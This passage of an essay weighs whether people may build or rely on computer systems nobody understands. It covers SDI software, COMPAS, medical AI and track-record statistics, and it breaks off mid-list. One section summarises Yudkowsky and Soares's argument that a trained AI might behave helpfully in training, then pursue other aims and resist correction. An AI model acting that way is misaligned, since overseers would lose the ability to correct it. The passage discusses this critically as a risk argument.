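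Winner also thought that complex systems give everyone in them an excuse. Lawyers for William Calley, the American lieutenant on trial for the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, argued that he was an insignificant part of the army's vast mechanism. Those above him said they hadn't known what was happening. In such a system, Winner wrote, "everyone is safe except the victims". But the court convicted Calley, so such excuses may be weak even if they are easy to make.

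Rosenberg's thesis on incomprehensible systems, which Weizenbaum supervised, explains how dependence turns into trust. Suppose staff use a large system whose workings they can't trace or predict, and it produces a surprising answer. They can redo the work themselves, which defeats the purpose of having the computer, or they can accept the answer, as they usually do. Rosenberg described this as crossing a threshold "from reliance to unjustified trust".

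A reliabilist would say that the trust may be justified. If a reservation system has booked the right seats for ten years, its users have excellent evidence that it works, however little they know about its code. Rosenberg's partial answer was that a system's real purpose often differs from the one its users think it has. Designers tend to leave out the parts of a problem that are hard to express in a program, so a system might have a good record at a narrower task than the one people trust it with.

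The American bombing of North Vietnam shows how this can happen, although the system was a military bureaucracy. Winner describes a study of the campaign as of July 1966. Intelligence staff were good at counting the bridges, roads and railway tracks that the bombs had destroyed. But the bombing was meant to weaken North Vietnam's ability and will to fight, and the study found no measurable direct effect on its operations in the South. The reports could be accurate year after year without revealing that the policy was failing.

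### A system nobody could test

A good record can't justify trust in a system that must work the first time it is needed. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a defence against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Its computers would have to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, and aim weapons at them within minutes. The organisation in charge set up a panel on the computing this would require. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy and did not oppose military work, agreed to serve on it. He resigned on 28 June 1985 because he thought nobody could ever have good grounds to trust this software. He published his reasons later that year in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

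Some of his reasons apply to all large programs. An engineer who tests a bridge under loads of 10 and 20 tonnes can reasonably expect it to hold 15, because a small change in load has a small effect on the bridge. But in software, one wrong character can change everything a program does, and a large program can be in so many different states that neither tests nor mathematical analysis can cover them all. Large programs become dependable only after people have used them for some time and programmers have corrected the errors that turn up.

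The SDI system would never have had that period of use. Parnas gave these reasons:

- The designers couldn't know how the enemy's missiles and decoys would behave, because the enemy would decide that and try to keep it secret.
- The enemy would also attack the network, so no part of it could count on the others still working.
- Nobody could test the whole system realistically without a nuclear attack.
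- The battle would be over too quickly for people to step in or for programmers to fix anything.

He also considered whether new methods could save the project. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property, was little help when nobody could say precisely what the program had to do. In his opinion, the AI programs of the time were no better, because researchers built them by trial and error, adding a new rule whenever they found a case that the old rules didn't handle. The behaviour of the resulting programs was usually hard to predict.

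The rest of the panel disagreed with Parnas and reported that the software was feasible if the system was sufficiently decentralised. The United States never deployed the system, so nobody found out who was right. But Parnas's argument applies even if the software would have worked, because no one could have known this in advance, and a government can't safely base its policy on a defence without knowing whether it works.

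Two months before Parnas resigned, an MIT student newspaper asked Weizenbaum how people could keep building military technology that they knew would kill. He answered that they tell themselves technology advances by its own logic, so "if I don't do it, someone else will" (ben-Aaron, 1985, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*). He called this idea of autonomous technology "profoundly false" and said that, as an ethical principle, it would permit murder.

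### Systems that people grow

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the argument to current AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say engineers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them.

This changes the older argument in several ways, starting with where the ignorance comes from. Each piece of the patchwork Weizenbaum described had once made sense to the programmer who wrote it, and that knowledge disappeared as people left. No one ever had such knowledge of a neural network, so keeping better records or persuading the original team to stay wouldn't help.

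Yudkowsky and Soares also think that developers can't reliably choose what such a system will aim at. Wiener warned people to be careful about the purpose they put into a machine, which assumes that they can put one in. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training only selects for behaviour that scores well, and that many different inner drives could produce that behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness by favouring ancestors who ate energy-rich food. People then invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI system might behave helpfully in training and turn out to pursue something else once it has more options. If they are right, a machine could have aims that conflict with its owner's, which was missing from Wiener's comparison with slavery.

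Finally, they are writing about machines that would be better than people at nearly every mental task. Such a machine could resist correction, so developers would have to get it right on the first attempt, much as Parnas thought SDI's programmers would. Tests on weaker systems wouldn't show whether the developers had succeeded, because a weaker system lacks the same opportunities. They conclude that if anyone builds such a machine with anything like present methods and understanding, it will kill everyone, and they want an international agreement to stop the work.

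The evolution comparison makes it plausible that training could produce unintended aims, but doesn't show that it must. Evolution couldn't examine its results and plan a correction, while developers can test a system, look inside it to some extent and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that this works only while the system can't prevent it. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on Wiener and later writers, objects that people who worry about AI in this way often imagine an adversary that anticipates every move and escapes from every container, and that on those assumptions nothing could stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares see that as a reason not to build it. The case for a complete halt depends heavily on the factual question of whether real AI systems would come to fit that description.

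### The argument in numbered steps

These writers don't all make the same argument, but one can combine what they say as follows.

1. *Empirical:* Nobody can explain or predict the system's behaviour well enough for the purpose it serves, in time to act.
2. *Empirical:* Without that understanding, people can't reliably notice that the system is going wrong and change what it does.
3. *Empirical:* Neither tests nor past performance give good reason to expect that it will behave well in the conditions that matter most.
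4. *Empirical:* If it fails, it will do grave and perhaps irreversible harm, including to people who never agreed to the risk.
5. *Moral:* It is wrong to expose others to grave harm from something that one can't control and has no good reason to think safe.
6. *Moral:* Somebody must be able to answer for decisions that gravely affect people, by giving the reasons for them and accepting blame if they are wrong.
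7. *Partly empirical, partly moral:* Nobody can answer in this way for decisions that follow rules nobody knows.
8. *Empirical:* People are able to refrain from building the system, or to do without it.

Therefore, it is wrong to build or rely on such a system.

The case against building such systems includes two arguments, one about danger and one about responsibility. The argument about danger would fail if people could control a system without understanding it, or if its track record were good enough to rely on. The argument about responsibility might succeed even if the system were perfectly safe. Weizenbaum made both, while Parnas, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue from danger.

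Neither argument applies to every system that nobody understands. Some are unlikely to do grave harm, and an aircraft design that has flown safely for decades has a record that SDI could never have had. Both arguments also apply more directly to relying on a system than to building it. A missile defence that nobody switched on would waste money but could not fire. Yudkowsky and Soares think this distinction doesn't hold for a sufficiently capable AI, since it might act before anybody had decided to rely on it.

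The premise that people can refrain from building such systems is true of individuals in a different way than of whole industries. Weizenbaum could refuse to do a piece of work, and he was right that other people's willingness to do it wouldn't excuse him. But his refusal wouldn't stop others from building the system, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares ask for an agreement between governments.

### The replies of 1976

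AI researchers answered Weizenbaum's book as soon as it appeared. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, agreed that programs are often too complex for anyone to understand the basis for their decisions, and that managers had handed over some of their responsibility to technology. But he thought programs were more dangerous with poor managers than with competent ones, who understand the basis for a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override it.

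This is sensible advice for an organisation choosing between programs, but it is a weak answer to Weizenbaum. By Buchanan's own standard, no one could competently manage a program that nobody understands. A careful manager would have to refuse to use it, which is roughly what Weizenbaum wanted.

Buchanan also suggested changing the programs so that they could show the steps from problem to solution and answer questions about their assumptions and methods, which would make them less dangerous in anyone's hands. If this is possible, the argument fails at its first premise. Buchanan had reason to be hopeful, because he had worked on Dendral, which Weizenbaum had cited as a program that rested on explicit theory. But people had written Dendral's chemistry into it, and a neural network contains no such written rules to show.

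Buchanan also objected to the advice to renounce projects with unforeseeable side effects, because almost any research on energy, transport or communication interesting enough to matter in the next century would have them. This is a good objection to the advice, but it is weaker against the numbered argument, which also requires that the harm be grave and that people have neither control nor good evidence of safety.

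John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, argued in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that if the Defense Department builds wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers, one should criticise the assumptions and not rationality itself. That is fair if somebody can find the assumptions, but Weizenbaum had complained that nobody could find them in patchwork programs.

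Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, doubted that intelligent machines would pose this problem. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, Kuipers (1976) wrote that it was "exceedingly unlikely" that anyone could solve the very difficult problems of intelligence without a deep theory. If so, whoever built an intelligent program would already understand a great deal about how it worked. He turned out to be wrong, because developers have produced highly capable systems by training large networks without a theory that explains what the networks learn. More plausibly, Kuipers said that a human being is responsible for anything a machine does until people know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility. But holding someone responsible for a machine's decision doesn't enable them to give reasons for it.

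The most useful reply may be a question McCarthy asked when he proposed a public debate with Weizenbaum. He asked whether it would be immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, assuming that researchers tested its benefits and side effects with the precautions customary in medicine. Doctors prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, without knowing how. If trials can give people the same reason to trust programs, people may sometimes be justified in relying on one that nobody can explain, as the computer designer Danny Hillis later argued.

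## The case for relying on systems no one fully understands

Danny Hillis, who pioneered parallel computing in the 1980s, thinks people have already lost the mastery over machines that Weizenbaum wanted them to keep, and that they can do without it. In his 2016 essay *The Enlightenment is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, he argues that the Enlightenment taught people to control nature by discovering its laws. Computers were the high point of that ambition, because each step follows strictly from the one before. But people used them to build programs whose behaviour they couldn't foresee, and they built companies and governments that no individual could direct. He says people now deal with their own creations as they once dealt with nature, and "have learned to bargain with them".

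### Farmers and naturalists

In *Age of Enlightenment versus Age of Entanglement*, an interview from the same year, Hillis compared people's relationship with technology to a farmer's with plants. A farmer can get plants to do roughly what he wants without knowing exactly how they do it. In another part of the interview, which Web of Stories published as *The Entanglement needs a different paradigm*, he contrasted a rocket with the climate. Engineers can aim a rocket at the Moon because they know the equations of its motion. Probably nobody will ever understand the climate in such detail, but Hillis expected people to learn how to nudge it, which made him optimistic about climate change.

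Hillis called this influence rather than control. But by the definition used here, a farmer has a good deal of control, since he can see that a crop is wilting and water it in time, even though he can't predict the harvest exactly. He is an example of control with little understanding, but he has advantages that the owner of a new machine may not. Farmers have grown wheat for thousands of years, it wilts slowly, and one bad field seldom ruins a country.

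Some programs are already produced by a process that resembles breeding. A computer generates many variants of a design, keeps the best performers, varies those, and repeats this for many generations. Hillis describes simulated walking machines that evolved this way on the Connection Machine, a computer he designed. They exploited a rounding error in its hardware that the programmers hadn't known about. He thinks it may be a mistake to ask what a particular line of an evolved program is for, because nobody put it there for a purpose. He finds such designs beautiful, but grants that they have the problematic features of organisms as well as the useful ones. For example, a walking machine that depends on a rounding error might not work on a computer without that error.

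The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman took up Hillis's word "Entanglement" in his 2016 book *Overcomplicated*. In an interview with RealClearBooks, *Technology is Too Complicated*, he said that even experts can't fully understand some systems or their errors. In the book, he advises studying such systems more as a biologist would than as a physicist would. A physicist hopes to find a few laws that explain everything, while a naturalist collects specimens, describes the odd ones and builds up a picture piece by piece. An engineer's specimens are bugs, because they show how a system behaves, which may differ from how its designers described it. This is good advice for systems that produce many small bugs, but it doesn't settle what to do about a system whose first revealing bug would be a disaster.

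Allenby and Sarewitz (2011), in *We've made a world we cannot control*, explain why some ignorance will remain however much people study. Writing shortly after an earthquake and tsunami destroyed the Fukushima nuclear power plant in Japan, they use a reactor to distinguish three levels of technology. At Level I, the reactor is a machine that reliably supplies electricity. At Level II, it is part of a grid, which depends on networks for manufacturing, transport and communication. At Level III, it interacts with the movement of tectonic plates, fear of climate change and the demand for higher living standards, in ways nobody can ever fully understand. They complain that people argue about nuclear power as if only the lower levels existed, with one side calling reactors insanely risky and the other promising better ones.

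Allenby and Sarewitz regard ignorance at Level III as permanent and recommend learning to act well despite it. Farming communities already hedge against uncertain weather, and aircraft carrier crews build continual learning into their operations. Allenby and Sarewitz are surely right that nobody can foresee everything a technology will do to society. But engineers can explain a reactor at Level I, even if they don't fully understand its place in the world. A large neural network is obscure even at Level I, and the unforeseeable social effects of every technology are no reason to accept that.

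### Markets and medicines

People have long depended on processes that nobody could understand as a whole. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* finds the idea in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), where Adam Smith wrote that the number of people who help supply a common labourer's belongings "exceeds all computation". The economist Friedrich Hayek later turned this into an argument against central planning. In a 1945 essay, he used the example of tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, the price rises and manufacturers all over the world use less tin, although hardly any of them know why the price rose. Hayek thought this worked better than a plan, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no planner could collect it. If he was right, requiring somebody to understand the whole process would destroy the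 benefit.

This is a stronger claim than saying that people can tolerate systems they don't understand. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, admired a French project in which human "computers" produced huge mathematical tables. Each did simple sums without seeing their purpose, but a master mathematician could follow the whole project. Hayek's market works without anyone who can follow the whole.

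The participants in a market understand their own part in it. A tin buyer knows what he needs the tin for and can switch to aluminium. Economists can also explain in general why a higher price reduces consumption, even if they can't trace the causes of a particular price. The weights in a neural network, by contrast, don't understand anything, and researchers have no equally good general account of what a trained network will do.

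A 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber points out that human minds are often opaque to each other too, and even to themselves. It suggests treating opacity as a trade-off between the quality of a result and the effort of checking how it was produced. A manager who trusts an experienced buyer's hunches makes this trade-off. It is reasonable when the person who benefits also bears the consequences of mistakes, but the insurer with the inexplicable model saves money on checking, while the woman it refuses is harmed if the model is wrong.

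Medicine is a better precedent for deliberate reliance, and it answers McCarthy's question about a psychiatric program that had been through proper trials. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argued that doctors often can't justify a recommendation by linking it to causes and to the principles of their field, which critics of opaque medical software had said an expert should be able to do. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain.

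Randomised trials can give doctors confidence in a drug even when no one knows how it works. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. If the patients on the drug do better by more than chance would plausibly explain, the drug probably caused the improvement. A convincing explanation of how a treatment works can even mislead doctors. For most of a century, surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a theory about how breast cancer spreads. Trials later found that less drastic operations worked as well.

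A drug trial provides evidence only about the kinds of patients and uses that the researchers tested. Thalidomide, which a German company began selling in 1957, was an effective sedative. But nobody had properly tested it in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before doctors worked out the connection.

### How a record can justify trust

Reliabilism turns this practice into a theory of justified belief. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, apply it to computer simulations, starting from Humphreys's point that no one can check every step of a large simulation. If checking every step were the only source of justification, nobody could justifiably believe the results.

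They next borrow a principle from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, its next cup will probably be good too, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine is little evidence that the next will be good. By the same reasoning, a scientist may believe a reliable simulation's predictions whether or not anyone can follow its steps.

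In Goldman's theory, nobody has to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is too lenient for science, so they require researchers to give reasons for calling a simulation reliable. The reasons can come from four sources:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree;
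- the history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- the judgement of experts, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Researchers must be able to defend these methods in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán has since extended the theory to machine learning. A trained network has no equations to verify it against, so judgments of its reliability depend more on how well it has performed.

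Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that its doses are right. They doubt that a second program could settle whether to trust the first by explaining it, because staff would need a reason to trust the explanation too. But they also argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify acting on it. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because of the side effects. Both say they are putting safety first, and the program's accuracy can't show which of them is right.

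A more basic difficulty is that a program's record depends on which patients are counted. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that a program might diagnose a disease better than doctors in the population as a whole but worse in one community or for one group of patients. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. A patient who belongs to several such groups needs to know how the program performs for people like her, but the more precisely she describes herself, the fewer past cases there are to count.

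### The dispute over AlphaFold2

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, thinks that reliabilists overlook science's need for trust in people who can be held responsible. Modern scientists constantly depend on work they lack the expertise to check, so they have to trust their colleagues. This means more than expecting them to be right, because a colleague who fakes data has betrayed someone and must answer for it. Scientists can use complicated instruments and still rely on this kind of trust, as long as somebody understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. If an AI program is essentially opaque, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how it works, so the scientist who uses it has no one to trust in this way.

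Koskinen's example of what can go wrong is a small, garish sticker that researchers designed to confuse image-recognition programs. When the sticker was in a picture, the programs tended to label the picture a toaster, regardless of the lighting, the camera angle or what else was there. It isn't entirely clear why this works.

Jakob Ortmann replied in *Of opaque oracles* with the case of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Its developers entered it in a competition that uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently determined but not yet released, so the program couldn't have learned the answers in advance. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system if someone has convincingly shown that it is reliable in the context where they use it, and if the people who tested it deserve trust. The testers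 don't have to understand what goes on inside the network.

Ortmann has the better argument about AlphaFold2. A protein's shape doesn't depend on anyone's prediction, a laboratory can measure it, and the competition's organisers can answer for how they ran the test. His argument is weaker where no such measurement exists. Koskinen, for instance, worries about programs that make value judgments, such as which kind of error is worse. A test can't establish that such a judgment is acceptable unless people have already agreed on what counts as a mistake.

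Even for proteins, most AI predictions have not been tested. Laboratories have determined roughly 300,000 structures, while AI has predicted more than 200 million. *From Hallucination to Reliability (2025)* warns that errors in scientific AI are most likely to go unnoticed where human knowledge is weakest, which is also where scientists most want help. A biologist can measure a predicted structure before spending years working on it. This is a sensible way to use an opaque system, but it depends on mistakes being easy to discover before they do harm.

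### Judgment, handlers and normal technology

Soldiers and doctors often have to act before anyone can run such a check. Wood and Rebera, whose example of the weapon with a stop button appeared earlier, also propose a rule for using opaque systems. Their default is not to deploy one at all, and they treat human judgment as a limited supply that stress and fatigue use up. A commander might be able to handle the threats she faces now but be overwhelmed if the enemy opened a second front. Under their rule, she should first look for a predictable system or a subordinate with time to spare. If there is neither, she may give an opaque system a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles, to save her judgment for decisions that need it.

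The danger is that the commander would be relying on the system just when she is least able to supervise it. Wood and Rebera answer that, while she can still judge well, she must set limits on where, when and how it operates. They add that a commander shouldn't deploy the system without knowing what mistakes it might make.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that people should see themselves as handlers of such systems, like dog handlers, rather than as users. A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning but learns to read its behaviour, knows roughly what it can do, and is responsible for what happens. Wood also separates trust in performance from moral trust. A targeting system might have a perfect record of hitting enemy vehicles but never take account of civilians nearby. The comparison with dogs is useful for thinking about responsibility, but it assumes that the animal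 is much the same from one day to the next.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this case at the scale of a whole society in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organisations had to reorganise their work around them. They expect people to adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to learn from failures and use familiar safeguards such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restrictions on what a system may access. In a follow-up guide that September, they clarified that "normal" didn't mean mundane or predictable.

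This is the most direct answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, since none of these safeguards requires anyone to explain a network's weights. It depends on two predictions, that organisations will wait for good evidence before giving AI dangerous work and that small failures will come before large ones. Competition could make the first false, because a company that waits ten years for a safety record may lose its customers to one that doesn't. If small failures don't come first, people will have only a run of successes to judge the AI by.

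### What a clean record allows

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a run of successes is worth. Suppose that a system has the same unknown chance *p* of failing each time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* uses without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians ask what value of *p* would make such a record only 5 per cent likely:

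(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is still about 1 in 100.

For a film recommender, an upper limit on the failure rate, estimated from testing, is good enough. If testers look at 30,000 recommendations and find no seriously bad ones, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. A service that makes 10 million recommendations a day could still produce 1,000 bad ones daily, but the harm from each would be a dull evening. Viewers would complain, engineers would make changes, and ordinary use would provide more evidence. In this respect, a company can run the recommender responsibly without anyone understanding it, although counting bad recommendations would miss any slow effect on viewers that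 nobody had thought to call a failure.

If a system whose single failure would kill a million people runs for 1,000 days without failing, the upper bound on its chance of failure is 0.3 per cent a day. At that rate, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 days. Almost three years of perfect operation therefore can't rule out that a catastrophe is very likely within the following three. Lowering the bound to one in a million per day would take 3 million days without a failure, or more than 8,000 years.

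The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess. Someone who starts out thinking every possible failure rate is equally likely would, after *n* days without a failure, put the chance of failure on the next day at 1/(*n* + 2). After 1,000 days that is about 0.1 per cent, which is lower than the bound but still far too high for a system of this kind.

Testers could collect evidence faster by running 3,000 copies for 1,000 days, provided the copies failed independently and the tests resembled real use. But copies of one program share its flaws, and, as Parnas complained about missile defence, the dangerous conditions may never occur in a test. If a failure would kill everyone, a clean record is no evidence of safety, because anyone alive to look at the record will find it clean however dangerous the system is.

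For the most dangerous systems, people need evidence other than a track record, such as knowledge of how the system works or a barrier that limits the damage a failure could cause. Reliabilists can accept this, because Durán and Formanek never claimed that a track record was the only source of reliability. But this means the precedents of aspirin and the recommender don't carry over to these systems. Aspirin can harm patients, but it harms them one at a time, and doctors can stop prescribing it.

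### When an update ends the record

The number *n* counts uses of one system, but developers keep changing their systems. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where experts can't say why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Suppose a doctor accepts a program's diagnosis of a patient. After an update, the program gives a different diagnosis for a second patient who is identical in every relevant way. The doctor can't assume the newer answer is better, because training on additional data sometimes makes a model less accurate. Even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

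Updates also make what users have learned less reliable. Hatherley cites 2019 research that found people working with a machine-learning system performed much worse after an update, until they relearned when to rely on it. This is a problem for Wood's handlers, because a developer can in effect replace the dog overnight with another that looks the same.

Strictly speaking, an update sets *n* back to zero. If a hospital uses a program 10,000 times a month and the developer updates it monthly, no version can have a bound below about 3 in 10,000, even if the program has run for twenty years without a mistake. The developer could carry over the old record by showing that the new version behaves like the old one wherever it matters. Rerunning old cases is useful, but it shows only that the versions agree on those cases. With an opaque model, it is hard to justify expecting them to agree on the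 rest.

Leaving a program un-updated doesn't preserve its track record either, because the world changes. In one of Hatherley's examples, a celebrity falls ill with a rare disease, and many more people ask their doctors about it. A program that learned from the earlier patients may do worse with the new ones, even though nobody has changed it.

Hatherley considers the objection that doctors also change their minds, often without telling their colleagues. But a colleague can ask a doctor why. A small change to a model can also alter its answers abruptly, and one model may affect millions of decisions at once.

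Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose that developers track several aspects of a system's trustworthiness and notify the people affected when a change passes a set threshold. This is a practical compromise, because developers can't stop updating their systems and users would soon ignore notices about every change. The European Union's AI Act requires a fresh assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", but many smaller changes can still affect how a doctor should read the results. A doctor notified that an update has changed the results for elderly patients would know when to be careful. She would still have to wait for new cases to find out how often the program is wrong about these patients.

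## The case that people choose incomprehensibility and stay responsible for it

A hospital that relies on a diagnostic program nobody can explain has chosen to do so, and often could have bought a simpler program or insisted on better records. Some computer scientists and philosophers think arguments about whether to tolerate opaque systems tend to overlook this choice. They would rather ask who chose the opacity and what those people owe to anyone it harms.

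### Purposes, records and tests

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable and that no policy should accept that some must be. He thinks engineers who say they can't understand an algorithm are looking at it too mechanically. Somebody built the system for a purpose and judged it good enough for that purpose, and other people can examine that judgment even if they can't follow the calculations. An advertising company may not know why its software showed a particular person a particular advert, but it knows what it wants the software to achieve and measures whether it does, since otherwise it wouldn't keep paying to maintain it.

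On this view, people can understand a system in two ways. One is to learn what its designers wanted, how they tried to achieve it and which alternatives they rejected. In aviation, designers begin with properties that must always hold. If a pilot's control must always move a surface on the wing, they may fit several actuators so that the surface still moves if one fails. An inspector with the design records can ask who set the requirement and how anyone knows the aircraft meets it. The other way is to compare the system's inputs with its outputs and with what happens afterwards.

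Kroll's example of learning from outputs is COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely an arrested person is to be arrested again. American courts use it to help decide who gets bail. The news organisation ProPublica checked its scores against later arrests and found that it wrongly rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll notes that this disparity followed mathematically from the groups' different arrest rates and a design requirement that a score should mean the same risk for everyone.

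Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that police later re-arrest 60 per cent of the people rated high-risk, whichever group they belong to, and that the program gives this rating to 60 per cent of those whom police will re-arrest. In a group of 1,000 people, police will re-arrest 500. The program correctly flags 300 of them, so it must also wrongly flag 200 of the 500 whom police won't re-arrest, or 40 per cent. In another group of 1,000, police will re-arrest only 300. The program correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700, or about 17 per cent. Anyone can work this out without the code. Somebody had already chosen which kind of equality the program would meet, and reading the code wouldn't tell a court whether that was the right choice.

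Kroll is less keen on asking programs to explain each decision, because a program will explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one, and people tend to believe machines. He would rather have regulators demand the records and tests. When a company has applied a learning program to data without considering what the results should capture, he calls the resulting inscrutability a choice, "perhaps one born of laziness", and the use of such a system malpractice. He also objects to treating the effects of software as unforeseeable, like some kinds of pollution, because this excuses the failures in advance. Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but they still have to meet a standard of care.

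Much of this seems right, and it fits the idea that a system is comprehensible only relative to a purpose. But Kroll infers too quickly that a company understands what its system does because it has reasons to think the system is adequate. Those reasons may be bad, and even good ones usually concern the system's overall performance, which doesn't help the woman whose insurer couldn't tell whether refusing her was a mistake.

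Kroll's standard is also demanding. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can't list everything people will do with it, so it can't test the chatbot for every use. Under Kroll's standard, a court shouldn't use the chatbot to set bail unless somebody has defined that task and tested the chatbot on it. Parnas argued that no one could realistically test a missile defence system. If he was right, nobody could meet the standard and the system should stay switched off. Kroll would then agree in practice with the people who say not to rely on such systems, although he would blame the engineers and officials rather than the nature of computers.

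### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that courts did not need a program like COMPAS. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, recommends using models that people can read from the start.

COMPAS can draw on more than 130 facts about a person, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Rudin compared it with a rule list that a program called CORELS had learned from records in Broward County, Florida, where ProPublica also got its data. This is the entire list:

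1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict another arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict another arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict another arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reported that the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid had reached a similar result in 2018 with records of 7,214 defendants from the same county. COMPAS was correct about 65 per cent of the time, and a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was correct about 67 per cent.

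CORELS finds short lists by minimising

*E* + λ*K*,

where *E* is the share of wrong predictions in the training data, *K* is the number of rules, and λ is a penalty that the user sets. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it prevents more than one wrong prediction per hundred people. The program can also prove that no other list made from the same conditions would do better.

A list that is wrong about a third of people isn't a good basis for jailing anyone, and an arrest doesn't prove that someone committed a crime. But a defendant can read the list and tell the judge that the clerk miscounted his offences, or that it is unfair to treat him as dangerous for being a 19-year-old man. After a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, he found a mistake in one of the answers behind his COMPAS score, but he couldn't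 show how much it mattered because the company treated the weights as a trade secret.

Rudin thinks that a readable model can often be as accurate as an opaque one when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and criminal record, though many engineers assume otherwise. If many different models predict about equally well, there is a fair chance that at least one of them is simple. She also objects to keeping the opaque model and adding a second one to explain it. If the explanation matches the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a defendant doesn't know whether his is one of those cases. If it always matched, the court could use the explanation instead of the original model. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when a readable one performs as well.

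That rule would handle many actual programs, perhaps including the insurer's, but it doesn't cover cases where the opaque model is clearly better.

### How far this applies to language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text. No one knows how to build a readable model that can translate, write software and answer medical questions as well as the best of these can. Rudin's argument that a simple model probably exists is also weaker for language models. Re-arrest is so hard to predict that a short list of rules does about as well as a long questionnaire, whereas language models have kept improving as developers made them larger. Text also doesn't come as a few meaningful facts that could go into a rule.

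Rudin extended her argument beyond short lists. Her group had built a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of typical examples, and it was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks. For language, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models in which almost all the weights were zero, so that each unit was connected to only a few others. They could then trace how a model chose the right kind of quotation mark to close a piece of quoted text. But they hadn't found a way to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the largest language models.

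So a company that wants the abilities of a leading language model can't currently choose a readable system, but it can choose what to use the model for. A court that wants to predict re-arrests could ask a language model to suggest a rule list, check the list against past cases, and use only the list. A rule list wouldn't work for a chatbot that has to answer whatever customers ask. Asking the chatbot to explain itself isn't a full substitute, since it may produce the kind of plausible explanation for a wrong answer that Kroll warned about.

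If no readable alternative exists, the claim that people choose opacity means only that they choose to build or use an opaque system. Whether they are responsible for everything the system does is a separate question.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Weizenbaum complained that responsibility had evaporated because nobody could find the authors of a program's rules. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made a different argument, which applies even if everyone knows who built the machine and the builders did their jobs well. It goes roughly like this:

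1. It is just to hold people responsible for something only if they had suitable control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for using it. If it does something else, the manufacturer answers.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
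4. Nobody can look inside a neural network to check what it has learned, as programmers can with explicit rules.
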